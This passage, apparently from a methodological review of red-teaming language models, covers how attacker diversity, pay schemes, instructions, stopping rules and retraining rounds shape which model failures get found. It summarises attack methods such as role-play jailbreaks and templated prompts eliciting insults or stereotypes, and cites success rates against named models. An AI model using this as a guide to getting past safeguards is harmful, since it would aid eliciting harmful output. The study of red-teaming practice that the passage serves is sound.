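| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 14.3% |

These figures are for attacks delivered as text. The experimenters say that the two columns cover slightly different sets of cases (42 and 45), so small differences would mean little, but this can't explain the large increase for GPT-5.4 mini. The programs clearly found attacks on this model that the experts had missed. They added nothing against GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, but that comparison favoured the experts, who had searched for attacks on those two models directly, while the programs had practised only on other models.

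## How attackers differ and why variety matters

The seven experts succeeded hundreds of times but missed weaknesses in GPT-5.4 mini that programs found. A count of successes can't reveal this gap, because it treats a repeat of an old failure the same as a new kind of failure. Organisers also need to know how varied the search was to judge how much of the model's behaviour it covered.

Variety can refer to the attackers, to one attacker's attempts, or to the failures they find. One kind can occur without another. For example, a thousand people can copy the same attack from a forum, and a single patient attacker can find ten unrelated weaknesses.

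| Variety | Common measure | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|
| Between people | Share of attempts from the most active people | Whether those people searched differently from the others |
| Within one person's attempts | Distance between the texts | Whether a different text is a different attack |
| Across the failures found | Number of distinct types | How evenly the failures are spread, and any type nobody found |

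### A few people make most of the attempts

Crucible's 1,674 users made a median of 18 attempts each, but the average was 128. Mulla and colleagues report that one user made 37,698 attempts, about 18% of the total. The less active half of the users together made at most about 7%.

One simple measure of this concentration is the chance that two attempts drawn at random come from the same person. That chance is Σ*p*², where *p* is each person's share of the attempts. The most active Crucible user alone brings it to 3.1%, so by this measure the 1,674 users provide no more variety than 32 equally active people would.

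Attacks were only slightly less concentrated among the crowdworkers who attacked Anthropic's assistant in 2022. About 50 of the 324 workers wrote roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks that Ganguli and colleagues collected. Those 50 averaged about 620 attacks each, compared with 28 for everyone else. Overall, the attacks were as concentrated as if at most 77 equally active people had written them.

These figures show whose behaviour the averages describe, but not whether the busiest people searched narrowly. Someone who made 37,698 attempts could have tried many different things.

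Nor do they show who is good at it. To estimate skill, Ganguli and colleagues fitted a statistical model of this form:

harmlessness score = target model + harmfulness of the plan + recruitment platform + worker + error

A separate model rated each of the assistant's replies, and the analysis used the lowest rating in the conversation as the score. The "worker" term measures how far a person's results differ from the average after accounting for the other terms. Some workers were particularly effective, but a worker could get an excellent estimate by repeating one good trick hundreds of times.

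### Repeating what works

Some workers reused their tricks. Ganguli and colleagues describe a template that asked for an insult, with blanks for the target and the first letter. With 20 targets and 26 letters, that makes 520 attacks. The researchers considered these attacks low-quality data and attributed them to the incentives on Mechanical Turk, where workers earned a fixed amount for every five conversations.

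Feedback encourages the same behaviour even when nobody is paid. Suppose an attacker has a trick that works half the time, while a new idea works one time in 20. Ten more uses of the trick will produce 5 successes on average, compared with 0.5 from ten new ideas. Anyone who wants successes will keep using the trick, and the success rate will look good.

Suppose two teams each make 100 attempts. Team A succeeds 50 times, always with the same type of attack, while Team B succeeds 20 times, twice with each of ten types. Team A has the higher success rate, but if two examples are enough for the developer to recognise and fix a weakness, Team B's results let the developer fix ten weaknesses and Team A's only one. After its first few successes, Team A learned little except how reliably its attack works. That can be worth knowing, and fifty examples may be better training data for that weakness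 than two, but they don't help the developer find the other nine.

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a measure that would reverse the teams' ranking. Its "discovery rate" is the number of unique, validated vulnerabilities found per unit of time. If each type is counted once, Team A finds 0.1 an hour and Team B finds 1, although their ordinary yields are 5 and 2.

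Automated attackers that succeed more often can try a narrower range of attacks. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), language models repeatedly tried to break into the same vulnerable computer system. Gemini Flash-Lite fully succeeded in 85% of its runs but never reused stolen login details, so it could miss any route that depended on them. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only 56% but took 98 different paths in 100 runs. In *OpenRT* (2026), one method succeeded against GPT-5.2 97.5% of the time with similar prompts, while a method with varied prompts succeeded 11.0% of the time. A varied search can also be successful, however. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) argues for tracking the variety of attacks alongside their success rate.

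### Measuring the spread

Software can easily measure how much the text of attempts varies, because the measurement doesn't depend on what the attacks are for. Deng and colleagues define a diversity score as 1 − Self-BLEU, where Self-BLEU compares each prompt with all the others and measures how many short sequences of words they share. A set of identical prompts therefore gets a diversity score of 0. An attacker who rewords one request fifty times would score well, because the score measures only wording.

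Distances between embeddings partly solve this, because paraphrases end up close together. But embeddings also reflect the topic, so two attacks that use the same role-play trick, one about medicine and one about elections, may be far apart even though a single fix might stop both.

Counting types of failure comes closer to what a developer wants to know. A plain count ignores how evenly the failures are spread, so *ASPIRE* (2026), an automated system for attacking agents, uses two other measures. It sorts confirmed failures by their consequence, by the method of attack and by where the attacker planted the text. If *p*ₖ is the share of failures of type *k* and there are *K* types, then

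Gini-Simpson index = 1 − Σ*p*ₖ²

normalised Shannon entropy = −Σ*p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ ÷ ln *K*

The Gini-Simpson index is the chance that two failures drawn at random are of different types. Entropy gives more credit for rare types. With a list of ten types, 100 failures could score as follows:

| How the failures are spread | Types found | Gini-Simpson | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of one type | 1 | 0 | 0 |
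| 91 of one type, 1 of each other type | 10 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 10 of each type | 10 | 0.90 | 1 |

All three measures depend on the list of types. When Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers tag a sample of 1,000 conversations using a list of 20 topics, "Other" was a common choice. A list that splits one weakness into five types will also make a narrow search look broad.

A collection of attacks leaves out whatever its contributors didn't think to try. The models in the 2022 study were trained partly on computer code, yet none of the attacks asked for harmful code. When a few Anthropic researchers with different ideas attacked the models informally, they found a class of role-play attacks that was missing from the crowdworkers' almost 39,000 attempts.

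### Assigning people different places to search

An organiser can wait for variety to appear or assign it. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, took the second approach at Google DeepMind. Before each conversation, software assembled a set of instructions from up to five parameters:

- **Rule:** which rule of the safety policy the attacker should make the model break.
- **Adversariality:** how hard to push, from low to high.
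- **Use case:** what the attacker should pretend to want, such as information or entertainment.
- **Topic:** a subject that the attacker chose before starting.
- **Group:** for rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the people the model should be made to demean.

The demographic groups were based on four race labels, three gender labels, and combinations such as Black women. In January 2024, 225 attackers held 8,360 conversations with one of the company's models, averaging 16.4 turns each. Weidinger and colleagues paid the attackers for their time, so the attackers had no reason to rush or reuse a template.

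Two other people then rated on a four-point scale whether the model had broken the rule, and explained their ratings. Medical professionals rated medical conversations, fact-checkers rated those about public debate, and members of the targeted group rated those about their own group. If the two ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read both explanations and added a rating.

#### Did the instructions widen the search?

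*STAR* claims better coverage, mainly on the basis of a plot of conversations. Weidinger and colleagues took similar numbers of conversations from their own data, Ganguli and colleagues' data, a public contest at DEF CON in 2023, and ordinary users who had flagged a reply as undesirable. They embedded each conversation, projected the embeddings onto two dimensions, and grouped them into 20 clusters by similarity. They judged by eye that their own conversations were well spread.

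The published counts for each cluster allow a more exact comparison. The figures in this table are calculated from them:

| Conversations | Gini-Simpson index | Share in the three largest clusters | Share about advice and recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *STAR* | 0.86 | 56% | 1.3% |
| Ganguli and colleagues | 0.88 | 52% | 0.5% |
| DEF CON contest | 0.90 | 43% | 0.4% |
| Flagged by users | 0.86 | 55% | 30% |

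By this index, *STAR* was slightly less varied than the two open-ended exercises, but its instructions did steer people to the intended areas. Its three largest clusters were gender bias, racism and medical topics. In the open-ended exercises, people drifted into areas that nobody had chosen in advance, such as passwords at DEF CON. This suggests that assembled instructions let an organiser control where people search, but not that they make the search broader. However, attackers weren't randomly assigned to assembled or open instructions, and the exercises also differed in their models, people and dates.

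The last column is more worrying because almost a third of the conversations that users flagged were about advice and recommendations, which all three groups of attackers rarely tried. Some of these complaints may have been about poor answers rather than harmful ones, and differences in the models' writing styles could affect the clusters. But an exercise can score well on variety and still miss a common source of complaints.

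The parameters revealed a pattern that a less structured exercise could easily have missed. The model was not significantly more likely to produce hate or stereotypes about one race or gender than another, but the combination of race and gender did matter, and the model did worse on some groups of non-White women. Finding this took no additional conversations because the software had already recorded which group each one targeted.

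#### Did it help to belong to the group?

Weidinger and colleagues assigned half of the attacks on each group to its members and half to other people. They also collected some ratings from people outside the group, for comparison.

| | Members of the group | Other people | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
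| Hate-speech conversations rated as breaking the rule | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Stereotype conversations rated as breaking the rule | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |

Members were not detectably better at making the model fail, but they rated more of the hate-speech conversations as failures. For both rules together, the published rates are 45% for members and 39% for others, though 39% can't be a simple average of two 41% rates.

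In their written explanations, members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Other raters more often objected when the model failed to challenge something offensive the attacker said, and they were more willing to accept a disclaimer as a defence.

An organiser's count of confirmed failures therefore depends on who confirms them. In 1,000 hate-speech conversations, group members would confirm about 90 more failures than other people would. The higher count is not necessarily more accurate. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people a remark is about have the best claim to judge it, which is a reason of principle, as well as of measurement, to rely on their judgments.

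### Attacking stereotypes about oneself

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) looks more closely at what this work is like for members of a stereotyped group. Kim, Lim and colleagues recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group that many South Koreans regard as inferior to graduates of the capital's prestigious universities. Each participant spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, to produce stereotypes about people like them.

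Participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful, a success rate of 63% and about 3.5 successes an hour. No one else confirmed the results. Participants who were more sensitive to bias had more successes (*r* = 0.49), but they may simply have counted more replies as biased.

Most participants struggled at first and improved once they had found an approach that worked, which many then reused. One participant used role play in five of eight attacks, changing the role and the situation each time. Participants said they would have liked to see each other's successful prompts. Sharing them would probably have raised the success rate and made the attacks more alike.

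Participants drew much of their material from their own experience. A private tutor, for instance, had heard that parents in one area wanted only tutors from prestigious universities, and built a scenario around such a parent. Several participants believed that an outsider could not have asked equally searching questions. Kim and colleagues had no outsiders to compare them with, and in *STAR* outsiders succeeded about as often as members. But *STAR* compared only success rates, so members could still have found failures that outsiders would not have thought to look for. Testing this would require sorting the failures by type and counting the types that only members found.

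The work was hard and often painful. Participants rated their effort at 8.4 on a scale from 1 to 10. Their distress rose by about 1.1 times the standard deviation of the individual changes, which is a large effect, and their negative feelings rose by almost as much. One participant became angry because she had succeeded so well. Participants also became more conscious of the stigma and thought less of their group, although their personal self-esteem didn't change significantly. Five of the 20 had reactions that led the researchers to recommend follow-up support.

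The average person might find it harder still, because Kim and colleagues excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma. But 14 participants wanted more time, and many felt they were protecting others. The study had no group that attacked the model on an unrelated subject, so we can't tell how much of the distress came from the personal topic and how much from trying to make a chatbot say cruel things.

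### Who succeeds

There is little evidence on how to predict who will find the most failures, partly because "expertise" has several meanings. Feffer and colleagues sort manual exercises by whether the participants were expert red teamers, experts in a subject, crowdworkers or members of the public. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) divided 92 people by how they rated their own knowledge of these attacks, from 1 to 10. Those who gave themselves a 5 counted as novices and those who gave themselves a 6 counted as experts, though a one-point difference in self-assessment is a weak basis for separating them.

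Expertise may help attackers find valid failures more than it helps them find failures often. Language researchers had a low success rate on film reviews, while a high share of the trivia experts' questions were acceptable. Both results fit this idea, but results from two such different tasks aren't enough to establish it.

*Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025) studied people attacking computer networks, with no language models involved. Stable differences between people accounted for 25.5% of the variance in how often they used each technique, but neither expertise nor demographic background significantly predicted which techniques they used. I expect the same of people who attack chat models, and a short paid trial is probably a better guide to someone's results than their CV.

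Ganguli and colleagues had 324 workers, but they couldn't test how background affected the attacks because their demographic survey was anonymous. Only 115 workers answered it. Deng and colleagues found that the personas their tool used to prompt ideas could be fairly stereotypical, so artificial variety doesn't fully replace real differences between people.

Language is the largest gap in the variety of attackers studied. *STAR*'s attackers all lived in the United States and wrote in English, and Ganguli and colleagues' workers were also based there. Kim and colleagues ran their study in Korean and uncovered prejudices that an American crowdworker probably wouldn't know about. None of these studies had people attack the same model in several languages, so their results don't separate the effect of the language from the effect of what its speakers know.

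## Instructions, pay and stopping rules

An organiser has to decide in advance what to tell attackers, what to pay them for and when to let them give up. These choices affect which failures people look for, and can change the reported figures by a factor of two or more.

### Paying more for confident mistakes

Pay matters most when the failures an organiser wants are much rarer than the ones that are easy to find. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011), a first account of the project, describes a company that keeps advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains any. If a classifier correctly labels 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones, someone checking random pages has to look at about 20,000 to find one hateful page that it missed, and will also find about 1,000 harmless pages that it wrongly flagged.

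The project therefore paid crowdworkers to submit the addresses of pages that the classifier would get wrong. It went through four designs:

1. Workers earned 1 cent for every five addresses and up to 50 cents for each one that fooled the classifier. Other people had to judge each page first, which took from a few minutes to a few hours, so workers couldn't tell how well they were doing.
2. Workers saw the classifier's verdict immediately and received provisional points, which became money once the judges had confirmed the error. But they mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because those were easier to find. Some submitted random addresses and always insisted that the classifier was wrong.
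3. The organisers split the two kinds of error into separate tasks, so that they could quickly reject pages of the wrong kind.
4. The bonus rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, up to the full 50 cents at close to 100%. Workers also earned a small bonus for pages that the classifier got right but was unsure about.

Attenberg and colleagues compared the final design with a standard check, in which people inspect random pages drawn equally from each band of the classifier's confidence. For adult content, the classifier was wrong on 16% of the pages inspected in this check and on more than 25% of the pages that workers submitted. For hate speech, the figures were 9% and 27%. The random check mostly found errors where the classifier was close to the right answer, whereas the classifier had been completely confident that the page was harmless in a quarter of the errors that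 workers found.

This comparison doesn't test the payment rule, because no group of workers earned a flat bonus. It also favours the workers, who could see the classifier's output and decide not to submit a page. The comparison leaves out the pages they tried and dropped but includes every page in the random check.

Whether such a rule leads people to look for severe errors depends on how steeply the bonus rises with the classifier's confidence. Suppose a worker can find a near miss, where the classifier is 55% confident in the wrong label, in 2 minutes, and a severe error in 10. A flat bonus of 50 cents pays $15 an hour for near misses and $3 for severe errors. If the bonus is 50 cents multiplied by the confidence, near misses pay $8.25 an hour, which is still more than severe errors pay. If the bonus rises from zero at 50% confidence to 50 cents at 100%, near misses pay only $1.50 an hour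 and severe errors pay more.

Attenberg and colleagues also found that a new classifier could learn to sort the workers' errors quite accurately. They conclude that the workers had found systematic weaknesses rather than isolated oddities. But workers who had found one weakness could earn more by submitting many similar pages, which would also make their errors easy to learn.

A follow-up, *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, also uses information to direct workers. Software first learns simple rules that approximate the classifier's confident predictions. Each worker then sees one rule and has to find an example that fits it but that the classifier gets wrong.

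### What each scheme invites

Later projects have rewarded people per task, per success, with prizes or with points. *CommonsenseQA 2.0* (Talmor, Yoran and colleagues, 2022) used points in a game where players tried to mislead a model with yes-or-no questions.

| Scheme | Example | What it invites | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pay per task | Ganguli and colleagues' conversations | Finishing quickly, for instance with a template | Pay for time |
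| Pay only for successes | Bartolo and colleagues' questions about Wikipedia passages | Ambiguous examples, and giving up on a robust model | Confirm examples before paying, and pay more as the model improves |
| Base pay and a bonus per success | Sheng and colleagues' questions about photographs | Reusing one trick | Pay less for repeats |
| Prizes | The trivia competition behind AdvQA | Long efforts by a few skilled people, and little reason for others to stay | Add smaller prizes for new kinds of failure |
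| Points | Talmor and colleagues' game | Whatever earns the most points per minute | Check what a dishonest player would earn |

None of these projects randomly assigned people to different schemes, so the third column mostly lists behavior that would benefit a worker under each scheme, rather than measured effects.

Under all of these schemes, a worker can earn the same bonus for copying a successful attack from a forum as for inventing one, unless the organiser compares each submission with earlier ones. Invalid examples are a bigger risk when the organiser pays before checking them. Sheng and colleagues paid their bonus only for confirmed failures.

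When workers are paid only for success, they also earn less if the model is harder to fool. In *Models in the Loop*, crowdworkers without help found 0.7 valid model failures an hour, so they would have needed about $17 for each one to earn $12 an hour from successes alone. Kaushik and colleagues paid a bonus of 15 cents for fooling a weaker model, which would have added about 10 cents an hour at that rate. If the bonus stays the same while models improve, people have less and less reason to try.

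### A game with penalties

Talmor and colleagues' game suggested a topic ("playing card") and a phrase ("is capable of") to each player. The player wrote a question or statement, such as "A playing card is capable of cutting soft cheese", saw the model's answer, and marked it right or wrong. Players also checked one another's questions. They received $4.40 when they reached 300 points, or about 1.5 cents a point.

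| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| The model is wrong | +5 |
| The model is wrong and the question uses the suggested phrase | a further +4 |
| The model is wrong and the question uses the suggested topic | a further +4 |
| The model is right | +3 |
| The final answer differs from the player's | −2 |
| The organisers discard the question | −3 |
| The player checks someone else's question | +2 |
| The player gets a planted test question wrong while checking | −1 |

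The extra points seem to have worked. In the final collection, 98.3% of questions used the suggested topic and 85.6% used the phrase. *STAR* also assigned instructions to its attackers, but here a player could ignore a suggestion and give up about 6 cents.

A player who used both suggestions and falsely claimed that the model was wrong would earn 13 points and lose 2, leaving 11, while an honest player would earn 3. By these figures, the deduction would prevent false claims only if the game also took back the original points, though Talmor and colleagues say that the deduction does prevent them.

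The organisers relied on strict selection afterwards, keeping questions only from players who answered at least 60% of the test questions correctly and had fewer than 30% of their own questions discarded. Of 2,537 players, 351 contributed to the final collection, and 55 of them wrote more than 85% of it. To catch obscure facts copied from the web, such as lobsters tasting with their feet, the organisers searched Google for every question and removed 421 that closely matched a result.

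Only 14,343 of 144,682 questions were kept, about one in ten. The published cost of $0.17 per question is probably per question written, not per question kept. In an average session, players wrote 32 questions and checked 26. At that ratio, the points for checking alone would come to about $0.24 per question kept, more than the published figure. If each question written cost $0.17, each question kept cost about $1.70.

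After Talmor and colleagues added a chart of each player's performance, the share of questions that beat the model rose from 26.8% in the previous ten days to 35% in the next ten. Later they began to notify players of rejected questions and introduced the 3-point penalty. Agreement between players and checkers rose by 4.8 percentage points, but the questions became easier for UNICORN, a larger model used for testing, whose accuracy rose from 66% to almost 70%. Talmor and colleagues think players had become reluctant to write anything that might confuse a checker.

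A rule that makes examples more valid can reduce the number of valid failures. If the share of valid questions rose from 80% to 84.8%, for example, valid failures would fall from about 27 to about 25 per 100 questions at UNICORN's error rates. The evidence comes from comparing earlier and later periods, not from experiments, and the organisers retrained the live model during the same collection.

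### When attackers have to stop

Sheng and colleagues collected questions about photographs for a dataset called AdVQA. A worker finished with a photograph after fooling the model once or after ten questions without success. After three failures, the worker could skip to another photograph.

Such a rule makes a model look easier to fool if the organiser counts attempts only in successful tasks. Suppose each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success and the limit is *n* attempts. The average number of attempts in the tasks that succeed is

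1/*p* − *n*(1 − *p*)^*n* ÷ (1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*)

The second term is the bias. With a limit of ten, it gives these results:

| Chance per attempt | Tasks that end in success | Average attempts in successful tasks | Attempts per success, all tasks included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 3.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 65% | 4.6 | 10 |
| 5% | 40% | 5.1 | 20 |
| 2% | 18% | 5.3 | 50 |

By the third column's measure, fooling a model that is ten times as hard to fool takes only 1.4 times as many attempts. That average stays below 5.5 however robust the model is, because people must stop after ten attempts. Dividing all attempts by all successes avoids this problem and, under these assumptions, gives 1/*p* for any limit.

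Sheng and colleagues report an average of 5.25 tries per confirmed failure, with a median of 4. At that average, 28,522 confirmed failures would take almost 150,000 questions, but they report only 75,669 examples in total. The total therefore can't include every question workers asked, and the validated model error rate of 37.69% isn't a rate per question asked.

If the total counts tasks, a rough correction is possible. Workers claimed no success in 42,595 tasks, each of which must have taken at least three questions. Adding those questions brings the total to about 280,000, or at least 10 per confirmed failure. The average time of 226 seconds per confirmed failure has the same bias. If every question took equally long, workers would find at most about 8 confirmed failures an hour, half the rate calculated from the published average.

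Skipping adds a second bias, because people leave the hard cases. Suppose each question has a 20% chance of fooling the model on half the photographs and a 1% chance on the other half. If workers ask up to ten questions about every photograph, they need about 14 questions per success. If they recognise the hard photographs and skip them after three unsuccessful questions, they need about 8, although the model hasn't changed. They also fool the model on only about 3 of every 100 hard photographs, instead of about 10. Skipping is a good rule for an organiser who wants many model failures from few questions, but a poor one for an organiser who wants to know how a robust model fails.

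A worker who has to stop at the first success on a photograph can't write twenty similar questions about it, but can still ask a similar question about each of twenty photographs. Questions with a number as the answer made up 42% of AdVQA's test set, compared with 12% in the ordinary dataset it was based on. Counting was a real weakness of the model, and "how many" is easy to ask about almost any picture.

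*WinoGAViL* (2022), a game about associations between words and images, gave players only one attempt to fool the model with each example, so that the results would depend less on that particular model. A one-attempt rule also makes the success rate easy to interpret, but players can't use the model's response to improve the same example.

### How much the instructions matter

In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer and colleagues first compared the instructions in the 228 exercises and methods they reviewed, and sorted the differences into thirteen dimensions:

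- **What to look for:** how specific the risk is, how long the instructions are, whether they include examples, and whether they define harm.
- **Who attacks what:** the expertise required, the target system, and each participant's role.
- **How to work:** the rules of conduct, the method of evaluation, and the format for reports.
- **Under what conditions:** the limits on time or attempts, whether people work at the same time, and the incentives.

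Instructions for people usually begin with an objective and often list what is forbidden. Those for automated attackers usually begin by assigning a role, and many tell the attacker that ethical limits don't apply.

The experimenters then took five sets of instructions from real exercises by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (harm to autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that category, the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest added a particular poison. A small open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them against five target models, for a total of 22,500. Technical failures reduced this to 20,812. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash,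 scored the replies out of 10, with 6 or more counted as a success.

| Property | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | broad 18.3%, middle 16.1%, narrow 17.3% |
| Length | short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | with 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | with 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The effect of more detailed instructions depended on the type of harm. Narrower instructions lowered the success rate from 19.2% to 15.3% for harm to autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. For psychological harm, the rate fell from 20.7% to 16.0% at the middle level of detail, then rose to 22.7% at the narrowest. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe physical harm makes well-guarded models refuse. GLM-5.2, the largest target, failed on 13.9% of physical-harm attacks under the broadest instructions but only about 5% under the narrower ones.

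The evidence on length, examples and definitions is weaker because the experimenters didn't vary these properties independently. The averages imply that two of the five original instruction sets had examples and three didn't, and the same split fits the definitions. The gap of 7 percentage points for examples therefore comes from comparing two sets with three others, which may also differ in tone, rules or layout. Collecting thousands of attacks doesn't solve this problem, because they still come from only five sets. The ranking of short and long instructions also changes with the analysis, because short ones come out ahead once the statistical model accounts for the other factors.

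In the same statistical model, a typical change of target model would raise the success rate from 17% to about 21%, a typical change in the kind of harm would raise it to about 20%, and the remaining differences between the original instructions would raise it to about 19%. The four properties in the table explain only about 6% of the variation in success. The patterns held when the experimenters used an unnamed frontier model as the attacker, and again when they used it as a target.

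All the attackers were models, so the effects on people are untested, even though the original instructions were written for people. There are good reasons to expect people to respond differently. GLM-4.7-Flash refused to write attacks when its reasoning was switched on, and Feffer and colleagues think that definitions of harm may trigger refusals. A paid attacker is unlikely to refuse for that reason, and a definition could help them avoid invalid attacks. Examples could help people get started or lead them all to copy the same idea. An organiser can compare two versions of the instructions in dry trials by paying for a few hours' work.

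The study's broader point about coverage applies no matter who attacks. If the instructions name only physical harm, finding few psychological harms is weak evidence that the model avoids them.

### When a language model writes the attacks

Crowdworkers can now ask a chatbot to do their work. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 had seen language-model use in their data. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience.

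These are shares of researchers, not workers. One study that Velutharambath and colleagues cite estimates that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers use language models to write text. In another, 34% of participants on the platform Prolific said they had used a language model for open-ended questions. The survey could also understate the problem, since researchers can't report what they didn't notice. Of the 44 who noticed workers using language models, 64% pointed to the writing style and 64% to unusually fast work. Only nine had workers who admitted it. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to answer the survey.

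Fast work doesn't reliably indicate a problem in an adversarial task, because skilled attackers are fast too. Bonuses also make workers more tempted to use a chatbot, which could badly distort estimates of what people can do alone. Suppose people find one valid failure an hour alone and four with a chatbot. If 35 of 100 workers secretly use one, the average is about two an hour, so the organiser would report about twice the rate people achieve alone. Attacks written with a chatbot might also be less varied.

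This is a minor concern for the film-review experiment and other studies from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but a serious one for newer comparisons between people and models, because some of the "human" attacks may come from a model. An organiser who only wants to find model failures may not mind, and could allow chatbots and ask workers to say when they use one.

Preventing workers from using chatbots is hard. Most of the 44 researchers had expected it and taken precautions, usually warnings (68% of those who took any) or attention checks (61%). About a third had disabled copying and pasting, but a worker can still retype the text. A record of each edit would show whether a text grew gradually or appeared all at once, but it wouldn't catch someone who slowly retypes a chatbot's answer.

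### What organisers record

Many records of attacks don't show how people found the attacks. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026), 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets described their work, and 19 of them worked only with single prompts and replies. Such datasets can't show that an attacker needed five harmless messages before the one that worked, or what the attacker learned from the model's earlier replies.

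The datasets also tended to leave out who might be harmed and in what setting. People who reused a dataset usually adopted its definition of harm. One found that a well-known collection listed more than 100 harmful actions but most of its sentences were rewordings of the same ones. Another removed 100 copyright prompts because he disagreed with their labels. Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so companies may keep better records than these interviews suggest.

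Large competitions can produce too many chats to review by hand. One organiser had more than 2 million and said it was not feasible to hire people to read them all. Automatic judges can sort the chats, but interviewees found that these judges sometimes gave the same prompt different scores. Replies can also be hard to classify, for example when a model gives dangerous-sounding instructions that wouldn't work. If the organiser keeps only the verdicts, nobody can later reclassify the replies under a stricter definition.

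Reports often omit their instructions too. Feffer and colleagues found that some reports publish the full text, some withhold it to prevent misuse, and some don't describe it at all. Failed attempts are also often missing, since a list of successful prompts excludes them by design. If the log had included unsuccessful and skipped tasks, the correction for AdVQA would have been a simple division instead of an estimate.

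## Searching again after the model has been retrained

Developers collect failures partly to train the target model on them. They add the confirmed failures to the training data, retrain the model, and let people attack the new version. Each cycle is called a round.

If the retraining works, it fixes the weaknesses that attackers used most, so their knowledge of what works goes out of date. An attacker with a trick that works half the time needs two attempts per success on average. If the new model resists that trick and a new idea works only one time in 20, each success takes 20 attempts on average. In Ziegler and colleagues' study, contractors took about twice as long to find each adversarial example after retraining. Attackers may also do worse because the developer switched to a better model at the same time, which makes it harder to tell how much the retraining helped.

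### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

Nie and colleagues ran three rounds of their task, in which writers try to make a model mislabel a statement about a passage. In the first round, the model was BERT, trained on two standard collections of sentence pairs. For the second round, they switched to RoBERTa and added a fact-checking dataset and the first round's examples to the training data. For the third, they also added the second round's examples.

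From the second round on, each attempt went to a randomly chosen copy of the model, one of several, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy. This probably made the feedback noisier, because the confidence that writers saw could change from one copy to the next.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3, all texts | Round 3, Wikipedia only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa | RoBERTa |
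| Attempts allowed | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Apparent error rate | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% | 14.79% |
| Validated model error rate | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% | 6.92% |
| Published average attempts per validated error (median) | 3.4 (2) | 6.4 (4) | 6.4 (4) | 7.4 (5) |
| Examples per validated error | 5.5 | 12.4 | 11.6 | 14.5 |
| Average seconds per validated error (median) | 199 (125) | 355 (189) | 284 (157) | 337 (190) |

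The number of examples per validated error is 1 divided by the validated model error rate. These numbers are almost twice the published averages, which may leave out many unsuccessful attempts. Based on the published times, writers found about 18 validated errors an hour in the first round and 10 in the second.

The validated model error rate fell by more than half between the first two rounds. The passages still came from Wikipedia, but the type of model, its training data and the number of attempts allowed had all changed. The limit on attempts matters because writers use the extra attempts mostly on difficult passages. Suppose each attempt has a 40% chance of success on half the passages and a 5% chance on the other half. With a limit of 5 attempts, about 17% of all attempts succeed. With a limit of 10, only 13% do, although the model is the same. Nie and colleagues also raised the pay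 as the rounds became more difficult, which may have made writers try harder.

The second and third rounds are easier to compare, because both used RoBERTa and allowed 10 attempts. The overall validated model error rate rose slightly in the third round because the organisers had added passages from news, fiction, debates, court transcripts and instructions, on which the rate was about 9.0%. On Wikipedia passages, the rate fell from 8.07% to 6.92%. This improvement was much smaller than the one between the first two rounds, and the average time per validated error on Wikipedia passages did not rise. The switch to RoBERTa may therefore account for much of the earlier improvement, although retraining could also have diminishing returns.

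The writers may also have changed between rounds. Nie and colleagues don't report how many people wrote in each round or how many returned. The model's improvement could look smaller than it was if the later writers were more practised, or larger if many were new. An organiser can avoid this by having the same people attack the old and new models in random order.

The kinds of examples also changed. An expert sorted 500 validated errors from each round by the inference they required. From the first round to the second, errors that relied on numbers fell from 38% to 32%, while those involving names and references rose from 13% to 20% and those involving word meanings rose from 13% to 21%. This would fit writers moving away from weaknesses that retraining had fixed. In the third round, the share involving numbers fell to 10% or 17% (Nie and colleagues give both figures). However, the share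 of passages containing numbers had also fallen, from 73% to 42%, so writers had fewer numbers to work with.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Three rounds may be too few to show where the process leads. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20, which they made affordable by using only ten passages. Crowdworkers wrote statements that either followed from a passage or didn't, under one of three conditions:

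- **No model:** workers wrote statements without seeing a model's answers.
- **Static model:** workers tried to fool a version of RoBERTa that never changed.
- **Dynamic model:** workers began with the same RoBERTa, but the researchers retrained it after every round on everything workers had written against it so far.

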